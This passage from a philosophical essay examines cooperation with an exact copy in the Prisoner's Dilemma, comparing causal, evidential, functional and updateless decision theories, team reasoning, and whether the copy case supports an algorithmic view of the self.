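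When *w* is between 1/4 and 2/3, CDT's advice depends on *p*, the probability that West cooperates. If *w* is one half, for example, cooperating is worth 2.5 + 2*p* and defecting is worth 1.5 + 3.5*p*, so East should cooperate only if *p* is below 2/3. Against an exact copy, this advice never settles. If East leans towards cooperating, she becomes more confident that West will cooperate too, which makes defecting look better. If she leans towards defecting, the reverse happens. EDT avoids this problem because concern for West multiplies both of its values, 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, by 1 + *w*.

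Once *w* passes 1/4, the players are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would rather be the lone cooperator than have both defect. Larger stakes can restore the dilemma. A reader's comment on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by Yudkowsky, gives an example in which each player cares half as much about the other as about herself. A lone defector gets 10 and a lone cooperator loses 5, while mutual cooperation still pays 3 each and mutual defection 1. When each player also counts half of the other's payoff, lone defection is worth 7.5 to her, mutual cooperation 4.5, mutual defection 1.5 and lone cooperation 0, which are the original payoffs multiplied by 1.5. But no stakes can restore the dilemma when *w* is 1, because both players then value each outcome at the sum of their payoffs and so always agree about which outcome is better.

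Even equal concern doesn't always lead to cooperation. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, give a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 10 for a lone defector, 8 for joint cooperation, 6 for joint defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. If both players care only about their average payoff, joint cooperation is worth 8, joint defection 6, and cooperation by only one player 5. A player who expects the other to defect should therefore defect too. Cooperating would be the better reply only if her *w* were above 1.5, which means caring more about the other player than about herself.

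Gold and Sugden compare this to a game called *Hi-Lo*, in which two players each pick "high" or "low". They get a large prize if both pick high, a small one if both pick low, and nothing if they differ. Nearly everyone picks high. Yet standard game theory implies only that each player should pick whatever she expects the other to pick, so two players who both expect low should both pick low. The players already have the same aim, so caring more about each other won't help them. They need a reason to expect "high" from each other, or a single decision that covers both moves.

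### Keeping concern out of the story

If people would cooperate with a copy because they feel warmly towards it, their judgement doesn't count against CDT, since under CDT anyone who cares enough about the other player should cooperate too. The copy case therefore tests theories of choice only if the players don't care about each other.

Yudkowsky thinks the usual story of two prisoners fails because readers are supposed to pretend not to care what happens to the other prisoner, and people can't switch off their sympathy on request. So he replaces the other prisoner with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and the one substance that cures it can also be made into paperclips in the machine's universe. If both sides cooperate, two billion people live and the machine gets two paperclips. If both defect, one billion live and it gets one.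 If only the humans defect, three billion live and it gets none. If only the machine defects, nobody lives and it gets three. Hardly anyone would give up a billion lives to give a machine two paperclips, so readers really do prefer to defect while the machine cooperates.

Yudkowsky's machine, however, is nothing like a copy of the reader. To get exact copies that don't care about each other, we could put one copy of the machine in each of two universes and have each want paperclips only in its own universe. The selfish program in *Can you control the past?* is a similar case.

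Someone can be selfish towards an exact copy. Most people would probably find it hard, but paperclip machines wouldn't. Exact copies can have conflicting interests even if they would describe what they want in the same words. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but will take opposite sides in a war. In the same way, East and West would each rather be the lone defector.

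Armstrong thinks selfishness is hard to define. Even a selfish agent has to care about herself a moment from now, or she could hardly make decisions, and copying makes it less clear who that later self is. He distinguishes agents who are *physically selfish*, and care only about one body, from those who are *psychologically selfish*, and would also care about a duplicate who existed in their place. But when both copies exist at once, neither kind of agent cares about the other copy. A selfish player in the copy case could therefore be selfish in either sense.

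He also calls selfishness unstable, because agents who could redefine it would have a motive to do so. If East and West came to care about each other equally, each would get 3 instead of 1 under CDT. A follower of CDT would have reason to arrange this only before the copying, as with binding herself to cooperate.

### If East opens the envelope

Suppose East opens one of Hofstadter's sealed envelopes before she chooses and reads that West has cooperated. She can't learn anything more about West's move from her own, so the correlation no longer gives her a reason to cooperate. If she is selfish, she compares her payoff of 5 from defecting with 3 from cooperating and defects, whether she follows EDT or CDT. If she cares about West as much as about herself, she compares their combined payoffs, 5 if she defects and 6 if she cooperates, and cooperates. East could therefore find out why she wants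 to cooperate by asking herself what she would do if she already knew that West had cooperated.

Once East has opened the envelope, though, the two are no longer exact copies, because only she knows the other's move. They couldn't both open an envelope before choosing, because each would have to wait for the other to choose.

Some agents would still cooperate without caring about West. An updateless agent follows the rule that would have looked best before she saw anything. Suppose each copy was equally likely to be the one who gets the open envelope. If their rule is to defect on reading "cooperate", one gets 5 and the other 0, so each could have expected 2.5. If their rule is to cooperate, each gets 3. An updateless agent may therefore cooperate for her own benefit, even though she would now gain by defecting.

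Economists have described another motive of this kind. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) models a person called *homo moralis*, who asks what she would get if others acted as she does. Her "degree of morality", *κ*, is the probability she assigns to each of them doing so in this imagined scenario. Even if she knows that the other player has cooperated, she values defecting at 5(1 − *κ*) + 1*κ* = 5 − 4*κ*. Cooperating is worth 3, so she cooperates when *κ* is above one half, even though she counts only her own payoff.

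According to *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), this has much the same mathematical effect as falsely believing that one's own act affects the other player's. In the model, a person can have this motive and also care about others. While the envelopes are sealed, it is hard to tell which motive she is acting on. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) compares players who follow a rule of this kind for their own benefit with players who act for each other's benefit. It reports that in symmetric games, efficient outcomes that suit players acting for each other usually also suit those following the rule for themselves.

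Psychologists have tested whether people playing against strangers choose differently when they know the other player's move. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, found that many people defected when they knew the move, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect*, saw the same pattern in 72 students who each played 150 rounds against fictitious opponents. The students cooperated in 35.9% of rounds when they didn't know the opponent's move, 30.1% when they believed the opponent had cooperated, and 19.9% when they believed the opponent had defected.

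Most of the cooperation remained when students learned that the opponent had cooperated, so it didn't depend on uncertainty about the other's move. Students who scored higher on a test of concern for others also cooperated more in all three conditions. But a fixed weight *w* doesn't explain the results. With the average payoffs in the experiment, a student would need a *w* of about 0.63 to cooperate with a known cooperator and only about 0.56 to cooperate with a known defector. Students should therefore have cooperated with known defectors at least as often as with known cooperators, but they did so much less often. They seem to have cared more about people who had treated them well.

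### Choosing as a team

Equal concern can leave two players stuck at joint defection because each is still choosing one move and guessing the other. Some game theorists think people sometimes use *team reasoning*, asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" A team reasoner works out which combination of moves would be best for the group, then does her part in it. She picks high in Hi-Lo and cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the pair does best when both players do so.

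Gold and Sugden explain that "I should defect" presupposes that I am the agent, while "we should both cooperate" presupposes that we are. Each conclusion follows from its own premises, even though the two sound contradictory. A person can't reason in both ways at once.

Michael Bacharach thought that how a player reasons depends on how she happens to see the game. He compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. A player who notices that both would gain from cooperating may see a problem for "us", while one who notices that the other could double-cross her may see a problem for "me". This could explain why, as Gold and Sugden report, 40 to 50% of people typically cooperate in one-shot experiments.

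A team reasoner has to allow for the chance that the other player isn't one. Let *t* be the probability that any given player sees the game as "ours", independently of the other, and suppose that everyone else defects. If team reasoners cooperate in the game with payoffs of 10, 8, 6 and 0, the players' average payoff is:

8*t*² + 2 × 5*t*(1 − *t*) + 6(1 − *t*)² = 6 − 2*t* + 4*t*²

If they defect, it is 6, so they should cooperate only when *t* is above one half. Exact copies don't have this problem, because they either both see the game as "ours" or both see it as "mine".

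Robert Sugden's version requires more assurance. A team reasoner does her part only if she has reason to believe that the others reason this way too, just as a treaty takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it. An exact copy can get this assurance by examining her own reasoning.

But team reasoning also changes what the players want. Gold and Sugden's team reasoners both choose as a group and try to promote the group's welfare, whereas two selfish copies share no such goal.

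Copies also cannot always do what would be best for a team. Suppose a lone defector gets 10, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each player gets 3 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect. A team would do best by having one member defect and the other cooperate, for a total of 10 instead of 6. Deterministic copies with identical information cannot split the roles this way, because they make the same choice. Gold and Sugden's definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma excludes games like this one.

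### Who the agent is

The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the individual isn't the only possible unit of agency. In *The limits of individualism are not the limits of rationality* (2003), she says that units of agency can overlap, so we also have to ask which of them should act. Acting as part of a group can be rational, and doesn't require individuals to stop caring about consequences.

She had already used this idea to explain why evidential reasoning seems sensible in some cases and foolish in others. In *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, she suggests that we find cooperation attractive because the prisoners have a collective power to cause a good outcome, not because one prisoner's move is evidence of the other's. This fits the smoking lesion case well, since Susan can't cooperate with a lesion.

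East and West together cause joint cooperation, but a causal theorist will reply that East controls only her half of it. Hurley answers that East should first ask which unit ought to act, she alone or the pair. But as Gold and Sugden explain, Hurley wants this choice to be guided by goals that don't belong to any particular agent. A selfish player has no such goals. She wants payoffs for herself, and if she starts by asking what she alone can do to get them, she is back to the argument for defecting.

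Other philosophers base the self on agency, which would connect the question of who is choosing with the question of who the person is. Christine Korsgaard, replying to Parfit in 1989, argued that the need to act unifies a person. Her desires may conflict, but she has only one body, so she must settle on one thing to do. Even if the two halves of her brain disagreed, they would have to reach a common decision before she could walk across the room.

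East has this kind of unity, but it doesn't extend to West. If East wanted to defect and West wanted to cooperate, each could do so without getting in the other's way. They act alike because they are built alike, but they don't need to agree.

In *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), Carol Rovane holds that a person exists wherever there is a commitment to reasoning and acting from a single point of view. Several human beings could therefore make up one person if they deliberated together closely enough, and one human being could contain several persons. East and West don't share a point of view in this sense, even though they have all the same thoughts. Each is committed to getting the most for herself, so they disagree about which of them should get 5 if only one defects. To become one person, they would have to resolve this disagreement. If they did so by counting both payoffs equally, they would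 no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### One decision with different aims

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* deals with agents who don't know which of several copies they are. It shows why an agent whose choice settles every copy's act still has to decide whose payoffs count. In one example, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one woman; if tails, two identical women in separate, identical rooms. Each woman may buy a coupon for *x* pounds that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She knows any copy of her will do the same, and she has to decide how much to pay.

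If she cares about the total gain to all the women, buying is worth ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − 1.5*x*, so she should pay up to 67p. If she cares about the average gain, buying is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so she should pay only up to 50p.

The price a selfish woman should pay also depends on whether she is physically or psychologically selfish. The two possible women are Beauty and Snow White, and heads is equally likely to produce either. If Beauty is physically selfish, she ignores Snow White's loss when Snow White exists alone. Buying is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ¼*x* to her, so she should pay up to 67p. If she is psychologically selfish, she counts that loss as well and should pay only up to 50p. At 60p, some of these agents should therefore buy the coupon and others should refuse, although all of them accept that they are deciding for every copy.

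When the copies share an aim, Armstrong can derive these prices from what a woman would want her copies to do if she could commit them in advance. Selfish copies have no common aim, so he needs a further principle that lets each agent ignore outcomes in which the copies act differently. He admits that causal theorists may object to this.

Armstrong extends the theory to agents who aren't identical by having them look for a *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on their joint decisions that comes true if both believe it. "We will decide alike" is one example, but "We will decide differently" isn't, because two copies who both believed it would still do the same thing. If East and West both accept that they will decide alike, each compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

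But Armstrong notes that causal theorists can be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking too, namely that the other player will choose as if the two decisions were independent. If East and West both believe this, they defect, and the belief comes true. Armstrong suggests that selfish agents could think of his extra principle as a deal that each would want everyone to follow. A selfish causal theorist who already has a copy would want the copy to keep the deal, but she would still gain 1 + *p* by breaking it herself.

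## Whether cooperation supports the algorithmic view of the self

A selfish agent can have reasons to cooperate with her copy and still think of herself as one woman in one room. Yet many writers on LessWrong think that if she should cooperate, that shows something about what she is. Garrabrant contrasts "I am an algorithm" with "I am a physical object" in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the 2021 discussion in which he sorted the eight decision theories. He thinks most decision theorists have never really considered that they might be algorithms. Demski, who also took part, adds that almost everyone who has thought about it much agrees that you control what sufficiently similar agents do. DiGiovanni was responding to this remark when he asked for an argument.

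The argument people seem to have in mind is this:

1. You should cooperate with your exact copy.
2. You should cooperate only if your choice settles what the copy does.
3. Your choice settles what the copy does only if you are the algorithm that both of you run.
4. So you are that algorithm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### Testing the premises

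Causal theorists reject premise 1. They can accept premises 2 and 3 and argue in the opposite direction that, because you are not an algorithm, your choice doesn't settle what the copy does, and you therefore shouldn't cooperate. Which way to reason depends on whether you are more confident about how to treat a copy or about what you are. DiGiovanni accepts premise 1 but is wary of relying on intuitions about problems so unlike the ones people normally face.

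His main objection is to premise 2. Someone who takes the physical view and follows EDT also cooperates, because her move is good evidence of the copy's. She needn't believe that her move determines the copy's. Premise 2 is therefore true only if such evidence is no reason to act, which is what defenders of EDT and CDT disagree about. A supporter of the premise could reject EDT on other grounds, such as its implication that one should pay in XOR blackmail. But she would then be relying on her judgement about blackmail as well as about copies.

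Kollin has a similar doubt about Demski's remark. Someone who says that you "control" similar agents may only be endorsing evidential reasoning, which is possible on either view of the agent. Kollin adds that academic decision theorists have also thought about such cases, and that most of them favour CDT.

Premise 3 is also open to doubt. Leslie thinks he ensures what his replica does without being his replica, and Spohn's agent determines both moves through a commitment she had before the copying. Both may be wrong about how much a choice determines, but neither treats the agent as an algorithm.

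Perhaps only an agent present in both rooms could settle both moves, but that agent could still be a physical thing with a part in each room, such as the sum of all her copies. Demski distinguishes identifying with all of one's instances from identifying with one's policy. The instances are particular brains or machines, and an agent who decides for all of them will cooperate with her copy without having to believe that she is something abstract.

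### How much the judgement counts as evidence

The judgement that you should cooperate might still be evidence for the algorithmic view, even if it doesn't prove it. How strong the evidence is depends on which theory of choice is right:

| | Physical agent | Algorithmic agent |
|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Defect | Cooperate |
| **EDT** | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Only CDT combined with the physical view recommends defecting. Suppose someone gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4 and then becomes certain that she should cooperate with her copy. This rules out CDT with the physical view. Two of the remaining three combinations include the algorithmic view, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

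The rise is larger if she started out more confident in CDT. Let *c* be her initial probability that CDT is right, and suppose that she gives the two views of the agent equal probability whichever theory of choice is right. Then:

P(algorithmic view | cooperating is right) = ½ / (1 − ½*c*) = 1 / (2 − *c*)

If she gave CDT a probability of 80%, her credence in the algorithmic view rises to 5/6. If she gave EDT 80%, it rises only to 5/9, and if she was certain of EDT, it stays at 1/2.

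These numbers are invented, but they show who can use the inference. Yudkowsky and Soares can, since they reject EDT and say that their own way of reaching cooperation is closer to CDT's. Garrabrant gets little support from it, because he is inclined to think that an evidential theory is right for an ideal reasoner, and so he would expect an ideal reasoner to cooperate on either view of the agent.

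The judgement that cooperating is right also counts against causal decision theory (CDT). Someone who gave CDT a probability of 80% should lower it to 67% once she is certain of that judgement. She could therefore respond to the copy case by giving up CDT and keeping the physical view of the self.

Her starting opinion of the algorithmic view also matters. If she gave it only a 10% chance and was undecided between CDT and EDT, that chance rises to 2/11, or about 18%.

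She may also be wrong that she should cooperate. Suppose she would feel sure that she should 90% of the time if that were true and, because she can't help caring about her copy, 50% of the time if it were false. If all four combinations start out equally likely, her feeling sure raises the probability of the algorithmic view only from 50% to about 56%.

Demski questions whether CDT and the physical view always lead to defection. Suppose an agent learns cause and effect from experience, and repeatedly meets a predictor who is never wrong. No experiment could show her that her choice doesn't affect the prediction, so she might follow CDT and still take only the opaque box. Demski admits that this argument involves contentious assumptions about how a follower of CDT learns. If he is right, an agent who played many exact copies might similarly conclude that her move caused theirs. All four combinations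 would then lead to cooperation, so the judgement would not be evidence for the algorithmic view.

### What exact copies have in common

Exact copies have the same kind of body, the same genes and the same past, as well as the same algorithm. The copy case can't show which of these gives an agent her reason to cooperate, because they all come together. Other cases vary them separately:

| Case | What the players share | Is each player's move a good guide to the other's? |
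|---|---|---|
| One deterministic program runs on two very different machines | Algorithm, but not body | Yes |
| Identical twins grow up to reason differently | Genes, but not algorithm | No |
| After the copying, a technician alters West's brain so that she always defects | Genes and past, but not algorithm | No |
| West formed by chance | Body, genes and algorithm, but not past | Yes |

Someone who would cooperate in the first and last of these cases but defect in the other two has some reason to think that a shared algorithm is what matters. But EDT explains the same pattern, because in these cases the players share an algorithm exactly when each player's move is good evidence of the other's.

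A thought experiment can separate the two explanations. In an imaginary town, the weather sways people's decisions however they reach them. Everyone cooperates 90% of the time on sunny days and 10% on cloudy days, and half the days are sunny. Two strangers who reason very differently play a Prisoner's Dilemma in rooms without windows, and neither can feel the effect of the weather. If one finds herself cooperating, it is probably sunny, and the chance that the other cooperates is 82%, the same as for Kollin's two players who only approximate FDT. EDT therefore recommends cooperating. FDT recommends defecting, because the strangers run different algorithms and neither one's decision affects the weather. Someone who would cooperate with her copy but thinks it foolish to cooperate here has a reason to prefer FDT to EDT. But many people will probably be less sure what to do in this town than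 about exact copies.

Even if a shared algorithm matters for cooperation, the agent does not have to be the algorithm. Similarly, a transfusion requires the patient and donor to have compatible blood groups, but this does not mean that a person is a blood group.

### Genetic decision theory

Kollin objects to arguing that a view of the agent is correct because it leads to good results. He invents a *genetic decision theory* on which an agent is a set of genes, and every body that carries those genes is the same agent. Suppose a woman who follows this theory plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her identical twin. She reasons that the two of them are one agent, so they will make the same choice. Joint cooperation would give her 3 and joint defection would give her 1, so she cooperates.

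Genetic decision theory recommends cooperating only because it defines the twins as one agent. Someone could claim that it outperforms CDT, just as Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT does. Kollin thinks this claim would be meaningless, because nobody has given any reason to think that an agent is a set of genes.

Kollin also argues that changing the view of the agent changes the decision problem. On the physical view, two agents play against each other, whereas on the genetic view, a single agent is in both rooms and has no opponent. CDT and genetic decision theory therefore apply to different problems, and he thinks the same is true of CDT and FDT.

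Kollin compares this to two moral theories that both aim to maximise pleasure but disagree about which beings are conscious. They will recommend different acts, but we learn nothing about ethics from the difference. He would settle what an agent is before comparing theories of choice.

One reader replied that the genetic view is objectively wrong, because twins who grow up together sometimes make different decisions, so anyone who treats them as one agent will make false predictions. Another pointed out that a follower of genetic decision theory would do badly against a twin who followed a different theory, because she would cooperate and the twin would defect. The algorithmic view doesn't seem to have this problem, since two systems that run the same algorithm on the same input give the same output.

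Kollin agrees that the genetic view is bad, but he says it is bad because it is inaccurate, which is his point. If the algorithmic view is better, its supporters should likewise argue that it is more accurate, rather than appeal to its followers' winnings.

For exact copies, though, it is hard to find a prediction that the algorithmic view gets right and the physical view gets wrong. A causal theorist can be certain that her copy will do what she does. As Kollin says, she could even accept that Newcomb's predictor has a copy of her in its head, and not care because she can't affect that copy. The two views predict the same move but differ over whether to call it *her* move.

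Kollin considers a better defence of the inference. People might require any acceptable view of the agent to lead to cooperation between copies, without explaining why. The copy case would then count directly against the physical view combined with CDT. He has some sympathy for this, but thinks people can often tell whether an intuition is about what an agent is or about how to choose. He finds it somewhat plausible that we determine what an exact copy does, rather than merely having evidence of it. But he also wants to cooperate with players who are only similar to him, and he doesn't think the algorithmic view can justify this without evidential reasoning.

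### Whether results can decide between theories

Yudkowsky and Soares put much more weight on results. They think anyone would be glad to hear that their beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted. If a different theory were correct, parents would have a reason to hide the textbooks that taught it.

They concede that any theory can do well in a problem built to suit it. Their example is *alphabetical decision theory*, which recommends whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward everyone who followed this rule and punish everyone else. The rule already does well in the copy case, because "cooperate" comes before "defect" and so two copies who follow it get 3 each.

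Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that alphabetical decision theory does badly in most other problems. This is true, but then a theory's success in the copy case counts for little by itself. A reader of Kollin's suggested a tournament in which followers of each theory face many different problems in a simulated world. Others replied that the winner would depend on how often each problem came up.

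Followers of CDT can even do better than everyone else in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai describes a population in which most people follow timeless or updateless decision theory, a few follow CDT, and nobody knows who is who. Suppose 90% follow Dai's theory and everyone plays a random opponent with the payoffs used here. Dai's followers expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 each if they all cooperate and 1 each if they all defect, so they cooperate. The followers of CDT defect and expect 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 each. Dai points out that the followers of CDT have no clear reason to want to switch theories. One reader replied that you always benefit when other people think their choices are linked to yours and you know they aren't.

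Philosophers have made similar points about Newcomb's problem. Greene (2018) argues in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the evidentialists' greater wealth in that problem does not vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't carry over to other problems. Wells accepts the causal theorist's reply about unequal opportunities in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, then describes a new problem in which he thinks the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument works against EDT.

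Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist who rejects FDT, notes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that decision theorists commonly accept that being irrational can sometimes make a person better off. In one of his examples, everyone knows that a person will never pay a blackmailer, even when paying would help her, so few people try to blackmail her. It doesn't follow that refusing to pay would be rational if somebody blackmailed her anyway.

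Oesterheld thinks there is no neutral way to measure which decision theory does better, even in a single problem. When exact copies play each other, one measure is the payoff each theory's followers get, which is 3 for EDT and 1 for CDT. Another is how much better or worse a player did than she would have done by making the other choice, with the other player's move held fixed. By that measure, a defector gains 1, because cooperating would have got her nothing, and a cooperator loses 2, because defecting would have got her 5. Evidential theorists will prefer the first measure and causal theorists the second. Oesterheld suspects that finding the right measure is as hard as finding the right decision theory.

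Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers on both sides say one theory does better than another without defining "better". He proposes comparing theories by the average payoff a population would get if education or policy made everyone in it follow the same theory. By this measure, which theory does best in Newcomb's problem depends on how the problem is set up. In the copy case, EDT and FDT would do better than CDT, because the intervention changes both players at once. A causal theorist could accept this as advice about what to teach and still ask what she should do when she controls only her own choice.

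*Decision Theory Anti-realism* questions whether some of these comparisons involve real choices. Suppose you fall off the Empire State Building and, as you pass the fifth floor, a "Floating Decision Theory" recommends that you float gently to the ground. You would prefer to float, but this doesn't count in favor of the theory, because floating isn't one of your options. A causal theorist might similarly object that joint cooperation isn't an option, since one player can't choose both moves. Her opponent can reply that nobody can choose to be the only defector against an exact copy either.

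### Dai's argument from consequences

Dai gave DiGiovanni a reason for the algorithmic view that doesn't rely on copies or winnings. He had adopted the view because it seemed the only way to make decision theory well defined. To compare her options, an agent has to know what would follow from each. If she is a program and knows her own source code *S*, "the consequences of my doing *X*" can mean whatever follows logically from "*S* outputs *X*". Dai doesn't see how to define these consequences on the physical view, because not even a superhuman intelligence could know every detail of itself as a physical system.

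His 2009 proposal for updateless decision theory works in this way. The agent treats the physical world as a very large program that runs *S* at certain points. She finds every point where the world runs *S* on the information she now has, works out what each possible output would lead to, and picks the best. In the copy case, the world runs *S* twice on the same input *x*, so East's payoff is:

*u*(*S*(*x*), *S*(*x*))

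This is 3 if *S*(*x*) is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect".

This gives a clear account of which events depend on a program's choice. As with FDT, though, the agent still has to reason about outputs that her program can't give. Dai assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine and leaves open how it would work. He says only that the algorithmic view could potentially make decision theory well defined, once somebody solves such problems.

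DiGiovanni replies that a physical agent doesn't need to know herself in complete detail. The concept of a decision may be vague, but people can still reason with it. The agent can ask what to expect if her brain goes through the process she calls "deciding to cooperate". This is an evidential question, and it has a clear answer in the copy case.

Dai's approach is also hard to apply to people because they don't know their own source code. He lists this among the unsolved problems of updateless decision theory, and told DiGiovanni that it makes him somewhat suspicious that the algorithmic view might be wrong. But he doesn't think the physical view helps. One reader suggested that people might have something like unconscious access to their code, since they seem to have an intuitive idea of which minds would count as themselves.

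This ignorance matters less for exact copies. A woman who knows that the other player is her exact copy also knows that the same procedure runs in both rooms, even if she couldn't describe any of it. She would need to know much more about the procedure to work out how her choice is linked to a friend's or a fellow voter's.

Another problem on Dai's list concerns selfishness. In his theory, an agent's preferences are about the world as a whole, so they can't single out one of two identical players as "me". But the players in the copy case are selfish, so East wants the money to go to East. If the agent is an algorithm that runs in both rooms, it is unclear which payoff is the agent's own. This doesn't change the recommendation, because joint cooperation is better for East, for West and for the two together. But someone who uses the copy case to argue that she is an algorithm starts with two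 agents who have different selfish preferences and concludes that there is only one agent, who can't have either preference.

### Whether algorithms are only descriptions

DiGiovanni finds it more plausible that algorithms are abstractions people use to represent physical processes. On this view, saying that two machines run the same algorithm means that they work alike in certain ways, just as two hills can have the same shape without the shape being a separate thing that pushes up the soil on both. A reader of Kollin's similarly objected that decision theory is about how physical systems should act, and that mathematical objects can't cause anything in the physical world.

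Some defenders reply that the algorithmic view is more general and includes the physical view as a special case, because an algorithm could simulate any physical system. DiGiovanni answers that people who use the algorithmic view to reach surprising conclusions make the further claim that it makes sense to think of oneself as an algorithm over and above one's particular body. Even if an algorithm could simulate every atom of East, it wouldn't follow that East is an algorithm.

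Dai had a further reason to take abstract objects seriously, the physicist Max Tegmark's *mathematical universe hypothesis*, which holds that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. If so, an agent could be a mathematical object and still be real. DiGiovanni objects that mathematics may describe physics very well without physics being mathematics. Anyone who accepts Tegmark's hypothesis has a reason to take the algorithmic view that is independent of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who holds the algorithmic view but rejects the hypothesis still has to explain how an agent could be abstract, and what makes it true that a given machine runs one algorithm and not another.

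### Transparent boxes and counterfactual mugging

Supporters of the algorithmic view also appeal to its advice about predictors. Most philosophers reject FDT's advice to leave the thousand when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, but Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a case from Parfit in which many people have the opposite intuition. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment, but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying when she promises to pay. Once the traveller is safe, paying gets her nothing, so CDT and EDT recommend keeping the money.

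Suppose death in the desert is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A traveller who would pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who wouldn't can expect to lose $990,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the thousand in the transparent box is the same decision as paying the driver. They suspect that people judge the two cases differently because of how they are described, or because it seems wrong to cheat someone who has saved your life.

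*Counterfactual mugging* separates the theories further. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid $100 had the coin landed heads. If it lands heads, the predictor explains all this and asks her for $100. The coin has landed heads. Paying would now only cost her money, so CDT and EDT recommend refusing. But before the toss, a rule of paying was worth:

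½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

An updateless agent therefore pays. The algorithmic view may make paying seem reasonable. If the agent is an algorithm, then on tails the predictor would have run or modelled that same algorithm, so she can think of her answer as also earning the $10,000 in that case.

But treating the agent as an algorithm is not enough to make her pay. Timeless decision theory also treats her as an algorithm, but it has her update on having seen heads, so it recommends refusing. Demski thinks the verdict depends on whether the theory is updateless. He also says someone could identify with their own algorithm, answer the ordinary Newcomb problem correctly, and still be confused by the transparent one, where the predictor responds to their whole policy.

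A physical agent can also pay the mugger if she follows the rule that would have looked best before the toss. If she adopted this rule before the predictor studied her, adopting it would have helped cause the prediction. The argument for paying is therefore an argument for choosing policies in advance, and people can accept it on either view of the agent.

The algorithmic view may also have consequences that count against it. Suppose the predictor uses the first digit of pi instead of a coin. It asks for $100 because the digit is odd, and says it would have paid $10,000 if the digit had been even. Some people argue that an agent who is an algorithm should ignore even her knowledge of mathematics when she chooses her policy, so she should pay. DiGiovanni finds this kind of updatelessness bizarre. If the algorithmic view implies it, someone who is sure that she should keep her $100 has a reason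 to reject the view.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) offers an explanation of the updateless verdicts that doesn't depend on what an agent is. It suggests that they come from something like cooperating with your past self, which it treats as a consideration separate from decision theory. For example, the traveller pays the driver because her earlier self in the desert would have wanted her to.

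This could also explain cooperation between some copies. On Monday, before the scan, Ruth would have wanted both future players to cooperate, so East and West can each cooperate out of loyalty to her. But if West formed by chance, the two women share no past self. East's earlier self could have influenced only East's move, so on causal grounds she would have wanted East to defect. Someone who thinks East should still cooperate with the chance duplicate needs another reason, such as that East's move is evidence of West's, or that both women run the same algorithm.

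The same writer's sequence of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, argues that people can accept all the practical recommendations in this way, but that the full picture behind them makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which it then defends as true. In the comments on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), Dai replied that his first post on updateless decision theory had stated its metaphysical assumptions explicitly. That post presented the agent as a program from the start, so in his case the algorithmic view came before the verdict about copies.
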